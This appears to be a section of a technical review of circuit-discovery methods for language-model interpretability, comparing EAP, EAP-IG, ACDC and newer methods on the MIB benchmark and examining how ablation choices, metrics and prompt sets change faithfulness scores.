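EAP-IG has a higher CPR than EAP in every row, and it is best or tied for best among the original methods listed in the *Findings* paper in seven of the eleven rows. The node method is usually much worse, and on ARC in Llama-3.1 it does no better than a random order, but it has the highest CPR for MCQA in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Ranking edges by the measured effect of cutting each one gave a CPR of 2.30 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, but 1.21 on IOI in Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.63 for EAP-IG.

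EAP and EAP-IG have CMD scores within 0.02 of each other in eight rows. EAP-IG is clearly ahead for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, and EAP is ahead for Llama-3.1 on MCQA and ARC challenge. This near-tie is consistent with the advantage that Hanna and colleagues found for EAP-IG, because most of their comparison covered circuits with up to 1,000 edges, about 3% of the edges in GPT-2 Small, and circuits that small have very little weight in CMD.

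### The 2025 shared task

A workshop on interpretability, BlackboxNLP, ran a competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team combined existing methods into ensembles:

- The parallel ensemble averages the edge scores of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, one that blends the prompts' embeddings and one that blends internal activations.
- The sequential ensemble starts Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores.
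- The hybrid ensemble averages all four of these sets of scores.

Another team, Nikankin and colleagues, kept EAP-IG's scores but changed the method for selecting edges. The third team proposed Isolating Path Effects (IPE), which scores whole paths from the input to the output. Cutting an edge disrupts every path that runs through it, while IPE adjusts the messages along one path to remove only that path's effect.

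| Method | CPR, IOI, GPT-2 Small | CPR, IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 Small | CMD, IOI, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
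| IPE | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

The hybrid ensemble has the best or joint-best CPR in all three columns. The *Findings* paper describes all the entries as better than or comparable to the strongest baselines, but this overstates IPE's results. IPE did well on GPT-2 Small but scored close to a random order on Qwen-2.5. Its CMD of 0.57 there is hard to explain by small circuits alone, because the circuits with up to 20% of the edges have a combined weight of 0.35. Unless some of those circuits missed the model's score by more than 1, the circuit with half of the edges missed it by at least 0.55. The edge-selection entry also had one bad result, with a CMD of 0.45 for MCQA in Llama-3.1, where plain EAP-IG has 0.14.

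### Gaps that are too small to matter

All but one of the CMD scores for IOI in GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 in this table are between 0.01 and 0.03. Because the scores are rounded to two decimals, a gap of 0.01 can come almost entirely from rounding. Even an exact gap of 0.01 could come from a difference of 0.025 in the faithfulness of the circuit with half the edges, which is too small to interpret.

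Nikankin and colleagues report their scores to four decimal places, and their results on two sets of prompts show how much the scores vary. The table lists scores for EAP-IG with greedy construction on the validation and public test prompts, and for their chosen improvement (integer programming with a minimum share of positive edges) on the public test prompts.

| CMD | Greedy, validation | Greedy, test | Improved, test |
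|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.076 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.140 | 0.185 | 0.182 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.123 | 0.088 | 0.091 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.045 |

Changing the prompts moved the greedy method's CMD by about 0.01 on IOI and about 0.04 on MCQA, which has only 50 prompts in each set. In five of the six rows, the improvement made a smaller difference than changing the prompts did. Two methods tested on the same prompts share some of this variation, so a somewhat smaller gap can be real. But without error bars, a lead of 0.01 on IOI or 0.04 on MCQA isn't enough evidence that the same method would win on new prompts.

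CPR varies more, because the signed circuits overshoot. Plain EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 on IOI in GPT-2 Small in the shared-task table, and 2.49 in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues. For Gemma-2, the scores are 3.20 and 5.62. Different test prompts and ways of building the circuits could both contribute. The difference for GPT-2 Small, 0.64, is larger than the hybrid ensemble's lead over EAP-IG. The ensembles may well be better, but comparing scores across papers can't show that they are.

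A single setting can affect the score just as much. When Nikankin and colleagues filtered edges with 5, 10 and 15 resampled datasets, the CPR for MCQA in Qwen-2.5 was 1.39, 1.25 and 1.08, respectively. This 0.31 range is ten times the gap between the hybrid ensemble and EAP-IG on that task.

### Gradients that allow for interactions: GIM and RelP

Some of the gaps between EAP and EAP-IG are too large to be noise. On IOI in Gemma-2, for example, EAP has a CPR of 1.29 and EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20. Better gradients can clearly change the curve. Edin and colleagues improve the gradients with Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which keeps EAP's formula but changes how the gradient passes backwards through the model.

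The starting point is a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. A head gives each token position an attention score, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The first two positions carry the same information (a value of 1) and the third carries none (a value of 0), so the head's output is 0.98. If a researcher removes the first position's score, the softmax shifts most of its weight to the second, and the output only falls to 0.96. Removing both scores reduces it to 0.

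The gradient has the same blind spot. With $a_j$ for the attention scores, $w_j$ for the weights and $g_j$ for the effect of weight $j$ on the output $z$,

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} \;=\; w_j \sum_{k \neq j} w_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Positions with the same information have equal $g$, so their contributions cancel. Only the third position contributes to the first position's gradient, which is 0.49 × 0.02 × 1, or about 0.01. An edge that helps the head attend to the first position therefore gets almost no credit.

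GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which evens out the weights. At a temperature of 2, the example's weights become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. Before a constant rescaling by the temperature, the sum in the formula is then about 0.04, four times its original value. The forward pass stays the same, so the model's behaviour does too. Edin and colleagues developed this correction empirically, by looking for gradients that matched the effect of removing several scores together.

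GIM also makes two older corrections. It treats the rescaling before each part of the model as a constant, so the remaining signals don't appear to compensate for a missing one. It also halves gradients that pass through a product. For example, if a query is $4x$ and a key is $5x$, their product at $x = 3$ is 12 × 15 = 180, and it drops to 0 when $x$ does. The gradient at $x = 3$ is 120, so the ordinary linear estimate of the drop is 3 × 120 = 360, which counts the full effect of $x$ once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct drop of 180.

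Edin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for GIM on MIB. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported in their paper on neuron circuits that a close relative, relevance patching (RelP), was the best attribution method on the benchmark. Like GIM, RelP holds the rescaling constant and halves gradients through products, but it also treats the attention weights as constants. This avoids the cancellation in the softmax but gives no credit to edges that work by changing where a head attends. GIM's correction is meant to keep that credit.

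### The current leader

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) introduced MAttr, the method that now leads the leaderboard by a wide margin. Its edge circuits average 5.6 on the private test data, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It leads on every combination of model and task, by between 46% and 343%.

Like Edge Pruning, MAttr learns masks by gradient descent, but it trains one ranking for all circuit sizes. Every component $H$ (an edge or a node, for instance) has a score $S_H$. At each step, the program draws a random size $k$ and computes the masks

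$$\alpha_H = \sigma(S_H + c_k)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and the common shift $c_k$ makes all the masks add up to $k$. It runs the model with these masks and changes the scores to raise the logit difference. A larger $k$ raises every mask at once, so the circuits are nested, like the Russian dolls in the name. For the 12 node-level tasks, Arora and colleagues trained on only 500 examples each. In their own comparison, MAttr was significantly better than every method they retested, including GIM.

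An average CPR of 5.6 requires faithfulness far above 1. The full model contributes only 0.25 to this average, so the nine smaller circuits must have an average faithfulness of about 7, weighted by their place on the axis. By the inequality, the leading circuits have an average CMD of at least 4.6, compared with about 0.75 for random circuits, which mostly have a faithfulness of 0. The leading circuits therefore match the model's behaviour much less closely than random ones do. Their training objective rewards this because it pushes the logit difference as high as possible instead of towards the model's own value.

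*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared MAttr's released node circuits with those from its own method, JuntaLearner, which learns a ranking by corrupting whole sets of components together. Over the 12 combinations, the average CMD was 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr, and most of MAttr's advantage in CPR came from overshoot. MAttr's curve also rose earlier on average, so it does find useful small circuits, but CPR doesn't show how much of its lead comes from them.

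### Areas over the logarithm of size

Both of these 2026 papers criticise the linear axis and propose a score on a logarithmic one. Arora and colleagues point out that overshoot at some sizes can make up for failures at others, and that large circuits dominate the area. Their alternative, compactness, replaces faithfulness with the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's answer. This share can't exceed 1, so overshoot earns nothing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues keep faithfulness but cap it at 1, and call the result the circuit recognition score (CRS):

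$$\mathrm{CRS} \;=\; \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, f(s_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights $w_j$ are the spacings between the sizes on a logarithmic axis. With MIB's ten sizes, each point gets 9% to 11% of the total weight.

The choice can reverse a comparison. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B:

| Score | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
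| CMD | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The early curve recovers some of the behaviour from the smallest circuits on. The late curve stays at 0 until the circuit includes about 1% of the attention heads, then rises above 1. It still does better on both of MIB's scores, because a faithfulness of 0 up to 1% worsens either score by at most 0.014. Rising above 1 also improves its CPR. The late curve has an area of about 0.03 above the line at 1 and about 0.02 below it, while the early curve has an area of 0.06, all below the line. The early curve is clearly better for someone who wants a small circuit to study.

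Sampling circuit sizes evenly during training creates the same bias. MAttr draws $k$ uniformly, so half of its training steps use circuits with more than half of the components, and only about 2% use circuits in the size range most interpretability researchers care about. When Arora and colleagues instead sampled sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, compactness improved and CPR fell. In their tests, older mask-learning methods trained at a single sparsity had high CPR but lower compactness than the simplest gradient method.

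A logarithmic score also depends on an arbitrary choice of smallest circuit size. MIB's grid covers three factors of ten, from 0.1% to 100%. Starting at 0.01% would add a fourth, and a curve that is close to 0 there would lose about a quarter of its logarithmic area, while its linear area would hardly change. In GPT-2 Small, 0.01% is three edges, so the extra points would mostly measure whether a circuit connects at all. Small partial circuits can also determine the result, as they did when the logarithmic axis reversed Elimadi's comparison of two versions of GPT-2 Small. Capping the curve at 1 has a drawback too, because a circuit with a faithfulness of 7 then scores as well as one that matches the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several summaries of each curve, and report CPR and CMD alongside CRS.

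## How the evaluation setup changes the curve

Wang and colleagues reported that their hand-built IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues retested the circuit in 2024 on the same model and task and got close to 150%. The main change was that they cut the edges outside the circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* had already compared some ways of running such tests in 2023. Miller and colleagues look at a larger set of variations and break a test down into six choices:

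| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Units of the graph | Heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features |
| Where to intervene | Whole nodes, single edges, complete paths |
| Replacement value | Zeros, an average, another prompt's activation, added noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

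In a comparison of seven earlier studies, including the ones that introduced ACDC and the Greater-Than circuit, no two made all six evaluation choices the same way. Researchers must also choose a task score, such as logit difference or accuracy.

### What replaces an ablated edge

An ablated edge can carry zeros, the average activation over many prompts, the activation from another prompt, or a learned constant. The other prompt can be the paired corrupted prompt or a random one from the same dataset. Miller and colleagues call both of these resample ablation, while Li and Janson use the term only for random prompts, so readers can't tell from the term alone which kind of prompt a paper used.

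Replacing an edge's activation with zeros removes all the information the edge carries, but it can also push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Averages and activations from other IOI prompts keep the signal that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest using zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and averages if the circuit should explain only which name it outputs.

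A circuit's measured accuracy can depend heavily on what replaces the activations on edges outside it. One example is a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. The researchers who found it replaced those activations with averages. When Miller and colleagues used activations from other prompts instead, accuracy dropped to zero. With everything ablated, averages leave the model guessing among three sports, which gives 33% accuracy. Activations from a prompt about another athlete push it towards a specific wrong sport, which gives 0%. This doesn't refute the original claim, which was about where the model recalls the fact and not about the full circuit.

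Problems also arise when the search and the test use different replacement values. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two older methods on tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. They defined the correct circuit as the edges needed when zeros replace the rest, but searched with activations from other inputs. Those activations preserve any information that all inputs share, so the search could drop the edges that carry it. The two older methods also removed whole nodes, although the correct answer was a set of edges. All three methods did fairly poorly. Once Miller and colleagues made the search and the definition match, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

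Bayat Makou and colleagues tested one set of ACDC circuits with three replacement values: corrupted activations, averages and zeros. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The corrupted prompt changes only the five repeated words. In five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the circuits predicted the target on 42% to 96% of prompts with corrupted activations and on 14% to 68% with averages. With zeros, the circuits in the larger models were close to chance.

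The test with corrupted activations favoured ACDC's circuits because ACDC had used such activations in its search. The corrupted prompts also match the clean prompts up to the repeated words, so a cut edge still carries its normal value at every earlier position. Averages remove the information about which words were there. This probably explains why averages were the lenient option in the sports example and a strict one here.

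### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that ablation can harm a model in two ways. Deletion removes information that later parts need. Spoofing gives those parts information that is false or that conflicts with what the remaining edges carry.

Suppose an edge carries +1 if the first name is right and −1 if the second is, and the model gives the indicated name a probability of 95%. Replacing the value with 0 leaves both names at 50%, for a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Taking the value from a random prompt gives the correct signal half the time and the wrong one otherwise, for an average loss of (0.05 + 3.00)/2 = 1.52. Neither replacement contains any information about the current prompt, so the additional 0.83 comes entirely from spoofing, in which the inserted value misleads the model.

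Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* \;=\; \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, L\big(M_{A}(X, a),\; M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the full model's output on prompt $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when component $A$ is fixed at $a$, and $L$ is the loss, which is KL divergence in the circuit experiments. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, $a^*$. Using activations from random prompts, for instance, amounts to picking constants at random, and their average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by starting from the average activation and improving it with gradient descent.

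For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, replacing the activations on excluded edges with optimal constants gave a KL divergence 32% lower than using corrupted activations, 62% lower than using averages and 88% lower than using activations from random prompts. The gap was wider for smaller circuits, so the replacement value affects the shape of the curve as well as its height. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits separately under each type of replacement, so these percentages compare different sets of edges.

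Uniform gradient sampling is a search method that learns a probability of keeping each edge. With corrupted activations as replacement values, it found an IOI circuit with 385 edges and a divergence of 0.22, which was 48% lower than ACDC's best result at a similar size. Changing the replacement value can affect divergence more than changing the discovery method.

The comparison with corrupted activations is the best evidence for spoofing. A corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the clean prompt, so its activations still carry some information about the clean prompt. The constants carry none, yet the circuits had a lower loss with them than with the corrupted activations.

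Li and Janson also compare against circuits that people had found by hand. With optimal constants, the best circuits of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual circuit on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. With the other values, circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones had a loss 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. They take this as a sign that the other tests underrate good circuits, which is plausible but assumes that the manual circuits are nearly right.

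A drawback is that the constants add trained parameters to the circuit. Li and Janson use one constant per node, which adds about 120,000 parameters in GPT-2 Small if each constant is a 768-dimensional vector. The constants can't encode whether Mary or John is the right answer on a particular prompt, but they can supply anything that all the prompts have in common.

The best ablation constants also depend on which edges the circuit keeps, and recomputing them for every candidate circuit would be too slow for ACDC or EAP. Uniform gradient sampling learns the edges and constants together. Mueller and colleagues use a simpler version in MIB. They train a vector for each component, with only that component ablated, so that the model predicts the task text as well as possible, and then hold the vectors fixed during the search. Two papers that report "optimal ablation" may therefore use quite different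 constants.

### The prompts behind the replacement values

Even an average depends on which prompts go into it and how many. Wang and colleagues averaged over IOI sentences with three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score rises with the number of these sentences, and that averaging over only about four reproduces the original 87%. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards specific wrong answers. The small number may have been an accident, because a public implementation of the test divides the requested number of prompts among the sentence templates, and the original code may have done the same.

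The choice of corrupted prompt can also make the faithfulness scale unstable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* includes a task about objects in coloured boxes, where the corrupted prompt asks about a colour that isn't in the list. On one version in Qwen2.5-7B, the fully ablated model scored almost as high as the intact one. Faithfulness divides by the difference between these two scores, so small changes in the scores had a large effect on it. One circuit's faithfulness reached 2.49, and redrawing the test prompts could shift a circuit's faithfulness by about 1.2. The paper excluded this version from its comparisons.

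### Cutting edges or replacing whole components

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing the heads outside it. This left every edge between two heads in the circuit intact, including edges the circuit didn't contain. For example, the heads that attend to the previous token could still send information directly to the Name Movers. Cutting these extra edges raised the score from 87% to nearly 150%, so together they must have been lowering the logit difference. Leaving them in made the circuit look closer to the full model than it was.

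Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a circuit for the Python documentation task. When they replaced whole heads, the circuit chose the right variable name on 58% of prompts, close to the model's 56%. The result was very different when they cut edges instead. The circuit also specifies a token position for each edge, and accuracy dropped sharply when they enforced those positions. Using averages instead of activations from other prompts raised the edge circuit's score substantially.

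Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how the gap between a strict and a loose evaluation grows with model size. They tested the edges that ACDC had selected under all five of their prompt conditions. The strict test kept only those edges, while the loose test kept every outgoing edge of any node that had at least one of them. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher on the loose test in the 70M model and 85 points higher in the 1.4B model, where it rose from about 12% to 97%.

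The direction of the test can cause a similar leak. If a researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores the clean outputs of the circuit's nodes, every later node receives those outputs, even through edges outside the circuit. The usual edge test, which starts from the clean prompt, avoids this.

### How to average the scores

The 87% faithfulness figure for the IOI circuit is a ratio of two averages. Miller and colleagues consider the average of the per-prompt ratios more natural. That average gives a substantially different number, although a few extreme prompts can dominate it.

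Even with the usual formula, an average can give some kinds of prompts much more weight than others. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, an EAP-IG circuit for IOI in GPT-2 Small had a faithfulness of 0.40 on prompts that mention the right name first and 0.76 on prompts that mention it second. It scored 0.73 on a test set that pools the two orders, whereas weighting them equally would give 0.58. Either the pooled set contains far more prompts that mention the right name second, or the gap between the full and the ablated model is larger on those prompts, which gives them more weight in a ratio of averages. The pooled score alone doesn't show that the circuit recovers less than half of the behaviour on one of the two orders.

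### EAP-IG at ACDC's circuit sizes

EAP-IG did well in MIB but very badly in the word-copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues. They ranked the edges with EAP-IG, kept as many as ACDC had, and measured how often the circuit's top prediction was the right word.

| Pythia model | Edges kept by ACDC | Accuracy, ACDC | Accuracy, EAP-IG at the same size | Size at which EAP-IG recovers half of the model's accuracy |
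|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.42 | 0.24 | 1.5 times ACDC's |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 2 times |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.96 | 0.09 | 3 times |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.93 | 0.06 | 3 times |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 5 times |

In the four larger models, EAP-IG recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC.

Bayat Makou and colleagues took the highest-scoring edges without checking that they connect, and warn that such a set may not form a working circuit. But MIB also takes the highest-scoring edges by default, so this can't be the whole explanation.

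The metric is a more likely cause. MIB's logit difference compares the right answer with one alternative, whereas accuracy requires the right word to have the highest logit in the entire vocabulary. Suppose a circuit gives the right word a logit of 12, the wrong alternative 5 and some common word 13. The logit difference is 7 in favour of the right word, but the circuit predicts the common word. ACDC minimises the divergence of the whole output, which favours keeping the edges that suppress that common word.

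Circuit size matters too, since MIB's area scores give circuits with up to 5% of the edges a combined weight of only 0.07. But size can't explain the whole gap either. If EAP-IG recovered nothing up to 10% of the edges, its CMD would be at least 0.15, but on IOI it is between 0.01 and 0.04. The comparison also uses circuit sizes that suit ACDC, because Bayat Makou and colleagues chose its thresholds to keep at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Scoring the same EAP-IG circuits by logit difference would show how much of the gap comes from the metric and how much from the task.

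### Which prompts define the task

"IOI" can refer to many sets of sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* has seven for GPT-2 Small. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits with 5% of the edges (about 1,625), each tested on new prompts of the kind used to find it. The last method in the table ranks edges by the measured effect of cutting each one.

| Version of IOI | EAP | EAP-IG | Measured cuts |
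|---|---|---|---|
| Right name first | −0.12 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Right name second | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Both orders pooled | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Extra sentence in between | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| "Person X" and "Person Y" as names | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Passive sentence | −0.52 | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| Three people | −0.85 | 0.56 | 1.06 |

Most of the EAP circuits have faithfulness scores near or below zero. The last column shows that 5% of the edges is enough for a faithful circuit in every version, so the low scores come from how EAP ranks edges. This is surprising because EAP's IOI curve levelled off near 0.6 when Hanna and colleagues tested it in 2024 with the same model and the same kind of corrupted prompt. Something else in the setup must have moved the curve, perhaps the sentence templates or the method of turning edge scores into circuits.

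The paper also tests each EAP-IG circuit on other versions of its task, at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. On IOI, the curves for different versions separate unevenly at small sizes, and the change that lowers the score most differs between models. The pattern is clearer on a task where the model reads which of eight objects is in which box and then names the object in one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first box in the list scored 0.80 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on last-box questions.

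The paper compared 136 pairs of versions from four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. The paper interprets those seven pairs as the strongest evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task.

Some of these failures may instead come from the search for the circuit. In GPT-2 Small, the EAP-IG circuit found on prompts with the right name second scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on passive sentences scored only 0.52 on them. Because the search can miss a better circuit even for the prompts it was run on, a low score on other prompts doesn't have to mean that the model uses a different mechanism for them. The paper allows for chance variation in the test prompts, but not for variation in the prompts used to find the circuit.

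Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the prompts' words were in the models' training text, and came to the opposite conclusion. In the 1.4B model, ACDC circuits for rarer and more common words shared about 37% of their combined edges. Two circuits for equally common words shared about 39%, so most of the difference came from rerunning the search on new words. The edges that appeared for only one frequency group also improved accuracy on the other groups, by 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. Varying word frequency is a much smaller change than replacing names with letters or asking about another box, so both conclusions could be right.

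Mixing tasks is a more drastic way to change the prompts. An EAP-IG circuit found on IOI in GPT-2 Small scored 0.63 on IOI and 0.24 on continuing a repeated list of names. A circuit found on the list task scored 0.60 on that task and −0.47 on IOI. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. The dataset therefore strongly affects which behaviour a fixed number of edges can recover.

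### Arbitrary choices or different questions

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation helps to define the task, so it makes no sense to ask for the best circuit for a set of prompts without saying how to isolate it. On this view, each setup corresponds to its own well-defined question, and different setups can be expected to give different answers. One could draw the stronger conclusion that a faithfulness curve mostly measures the experimenter's choices, but Miller and colleagues don't go that far.

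The compiled transformers support the second view, since the apparent failures disappeared once the search and the definition used the same criterion. The sports circuit also supports it, because two reasonable tests of that circuit measure different things. Replacing activations outside the circuit with averages tests whether the circuit does better than guessing, while replacing them with activations from other prompts tests whether it can outweigh evidence for a different sport.

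But some of the differences are measurement errors, such as those caused by averaging over four sentences or by testing the IOI circuit with edges that it doesn't include. Li and Janson would also count spoofing as an error, because they think the evaluation should measure how well the model could have done without a component. Their view is convincing for measuring how much information a component provides, but less so for studying how the model switches from one name to the other, because a misleading signal is then part of the experiment.

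Scepticism is safer when comparing curves between papers. If two curves come from different evaluation setups, we can't attribute the gap between them to the discovery methods.

### What a paper needs to state

To make its curve comparable with others, a paper needs to give:

- the graph and its total number of edges, including whether heads have separate query, key and value inputs
- the replacement value in both the search and the test, the prompts it comes from and, for an average, how many there are
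- whether the test cuts every unselected edge or keeps all the outgoing edges of selected nodes, at which token positions, and whether it starts from a clean or a corrupted run
- the rule for turning edge scores into a circuit
- the raw task scores of the full model, the empty circuit and each tested circuit, and whether averaging comes before or after the division
- the prompts for discovery and testing, with the share of each template and name order

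Raw scores are especially useful because readers can use them to spot a denominator close to zero and to calculate other ratios. Miller and colleagues think a few of these choices have a right answer, namely that a circuit made of edges should be tested by cutting edges, and a circuit with token positions should be tested in a way that distinguishes between positions. For the other choices, researchers can repeat the test under a second setup, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with mean and zero ablation.

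## Whether a good curve means the right circuit

If a circuit with 400 edges has 90% faithfulness, those 400 edges can produce most of the behaviour while all the others carry replacement values. People who search for circuits usually want to know something else, namely which edges the model uses when nobody replaces anything. Getting from the 90% to an answer takes four assumptions:

- A circuit that gives the right output with everything else ablated works the same way inside the intact model.
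- Of two circuits with equally many edges, the one with the higher faithfulness is the better account of the model.
- A circuit with few edges has few unnecessary ones.
- Nothing outside the circuit matters for the task.

### ROC curves and hand-found circuits

The most direct check is to run a discovery method on a model with a known circuit and count how many of that circuit's edges the method finds. Conmy and colleagues did this in 2023. The true positive rate is the share of the known circuit's edges that the method keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Plotting one against the other for a series of circuits gives a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under this curve is easy to confuse with CPR, but it doesn't involve the circuit's output.

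The area is the chance that a method ranks a random circuit edge above a random edge outside the circuit. Suppose a model has six edges, two of them in the known circuit, and a method ranks those two first and third. Seven of the eight pairs of one circuit edge and one outside edge are in the right order, so the area is 0.875. A random ranking averages 0.5.

The table shows ACDC's areas for three hand-found circuits and two that come from a compiler called Tracr, which turns short programs into transformers.

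| Known circuit | Edges | KL divergence, corrupted activations | Task score, corrupted activations | Task score, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 37 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| IOI | 1,041 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Tracr, proportion of a symbol | 10 | – | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Tracr, list reversal | 15 | – | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With KL divergence, ACDC beat both older methods on all three hand-found circuits. With the task score, it fell behind both of them on Greater-Than and IOI. (An area below 0.5 doesn't have to mean worse than chance here, because Conmy and colleagues assumed the worst possible curve between the circuits they had measured.)

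A method can also have a large area under its curve and still produce a poor circuit. GPT-2 Small has about 32,700 edges outside the Greater-Than circuit, so a false positive rate of 1% means 327 wrong edges. If the method also finds half of the right edges, its point is halfway up the left edge of the plot, far above the line for random guessing, but 71% of the edges in its circuit are wrong. ACDC did much better at one threshold, where all 68 of its edges were in the hand-found circuit and made up about a quarter of it.

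Syed and colleagues repeated the comparison for EAP later in 2023. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of the three hand-found circuits, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. On IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. But edges from several groups of heads inside the circuit, such as the S-Inhibition Heads, had scores centred around zero. A high score was therefore good evidence that an edge belonged to the known circuit, while a low score was weak evidence that it didn't.

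### How reliable the hand-found circuits are

All of this treats the hand-found circuits as correct. Both papers express doubt about this, and Conmy and colleagues think the circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones. Some of the edges come from coding decisions. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. For Greater-Than, they kept only the edges that start at early MLPs from one set in the original description, because the full set would have made up more than half of the circuit.

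The docstring circuit is the most doubtful. The researchers who proposed its 37 edges had no software for testing them. When Conmy and colleagues ran the circuit, its mean logit difference was −1.6, against 0.48 for the full model, so on average it gave a wrong variable name a higher logit than the correct one. ACDC's 258-edge circuit had a logit difference of 0.58. The area of 0.98, the best in the table for a hand-found circuit, therefore measures agreement with a circuit that fails at the task.

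An edge that counts as a mistake on a ROC curve may be a real part of the circuit that earlier work missed. At a low threshold, ACDC found a 443-edge IOI circuit with several heads that the original study doesn't mention. The ROC curve can't show whether those heads belong in the circuit.

### Models with a built-in circuit

Compiled programs avoid this doubt, because the compiler determines which edges matter. ACDC scored perfectly on them with zeros, and Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning recovered two compiled programs exactly, so both methods can find the right edges under good conditions. But the circuits in the table have only 10 and 15 edges. A compiled transformer also contains little besides its program, whereas GPT-2 Small uses the same heads for many tasks.

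InterpBench is a set of small transformers somewhat closer to real language models. They were trained by gradient descent, but with an objective that made them carry out a specified computation. Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model on IOI for MIB. Because they know its circuit, they score methods on it by the area under the ROC curve instead of CPR or CMD.

A method's rank on this model needn't match its CMD rank on ordinary models. If a built-in circuit had two interchangeable edges, dropping one would lower a method's ROC area without reducing faithfulness. Conversely, missing a few edges hardly changes the ROC area but can break every path to the output.

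*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng and colleagues) includes results for ten InterpBench models showing that output alone is weak evidence that a circuit is the right one. In nine models, EAP-IG's circuits gave the full model's answer more often on average than the built-in circuit with the same number of edges, and in the tenth they gave it equally often. So other sets of edges can match or beat the known mechanism at reproducing answers. These sets may still contain the essential part of the mechanism, because the paper's version of each built-in circuit keeps every outgoing edge of the nodes involved, which in one model turned 30 edges into 587.

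Conmy and colleagues also tested the methods on networks with no mechanism to find. They shuffled weights inside trained networks, which destroys the behaviour but preserves properties such as the average size of the activations, and then searched the shuffled networks for circuits that reproduce the original network's output. All methods got much closer to that output on the trained networks, so the circuits do depend on something the model has learned. But part of a good curve can come from the search itself, because both older methods also made progress on the shuffled networks when they replaced activations with zeros, and the one that learns which nodes to keep made some progress with corrupted activations.

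### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

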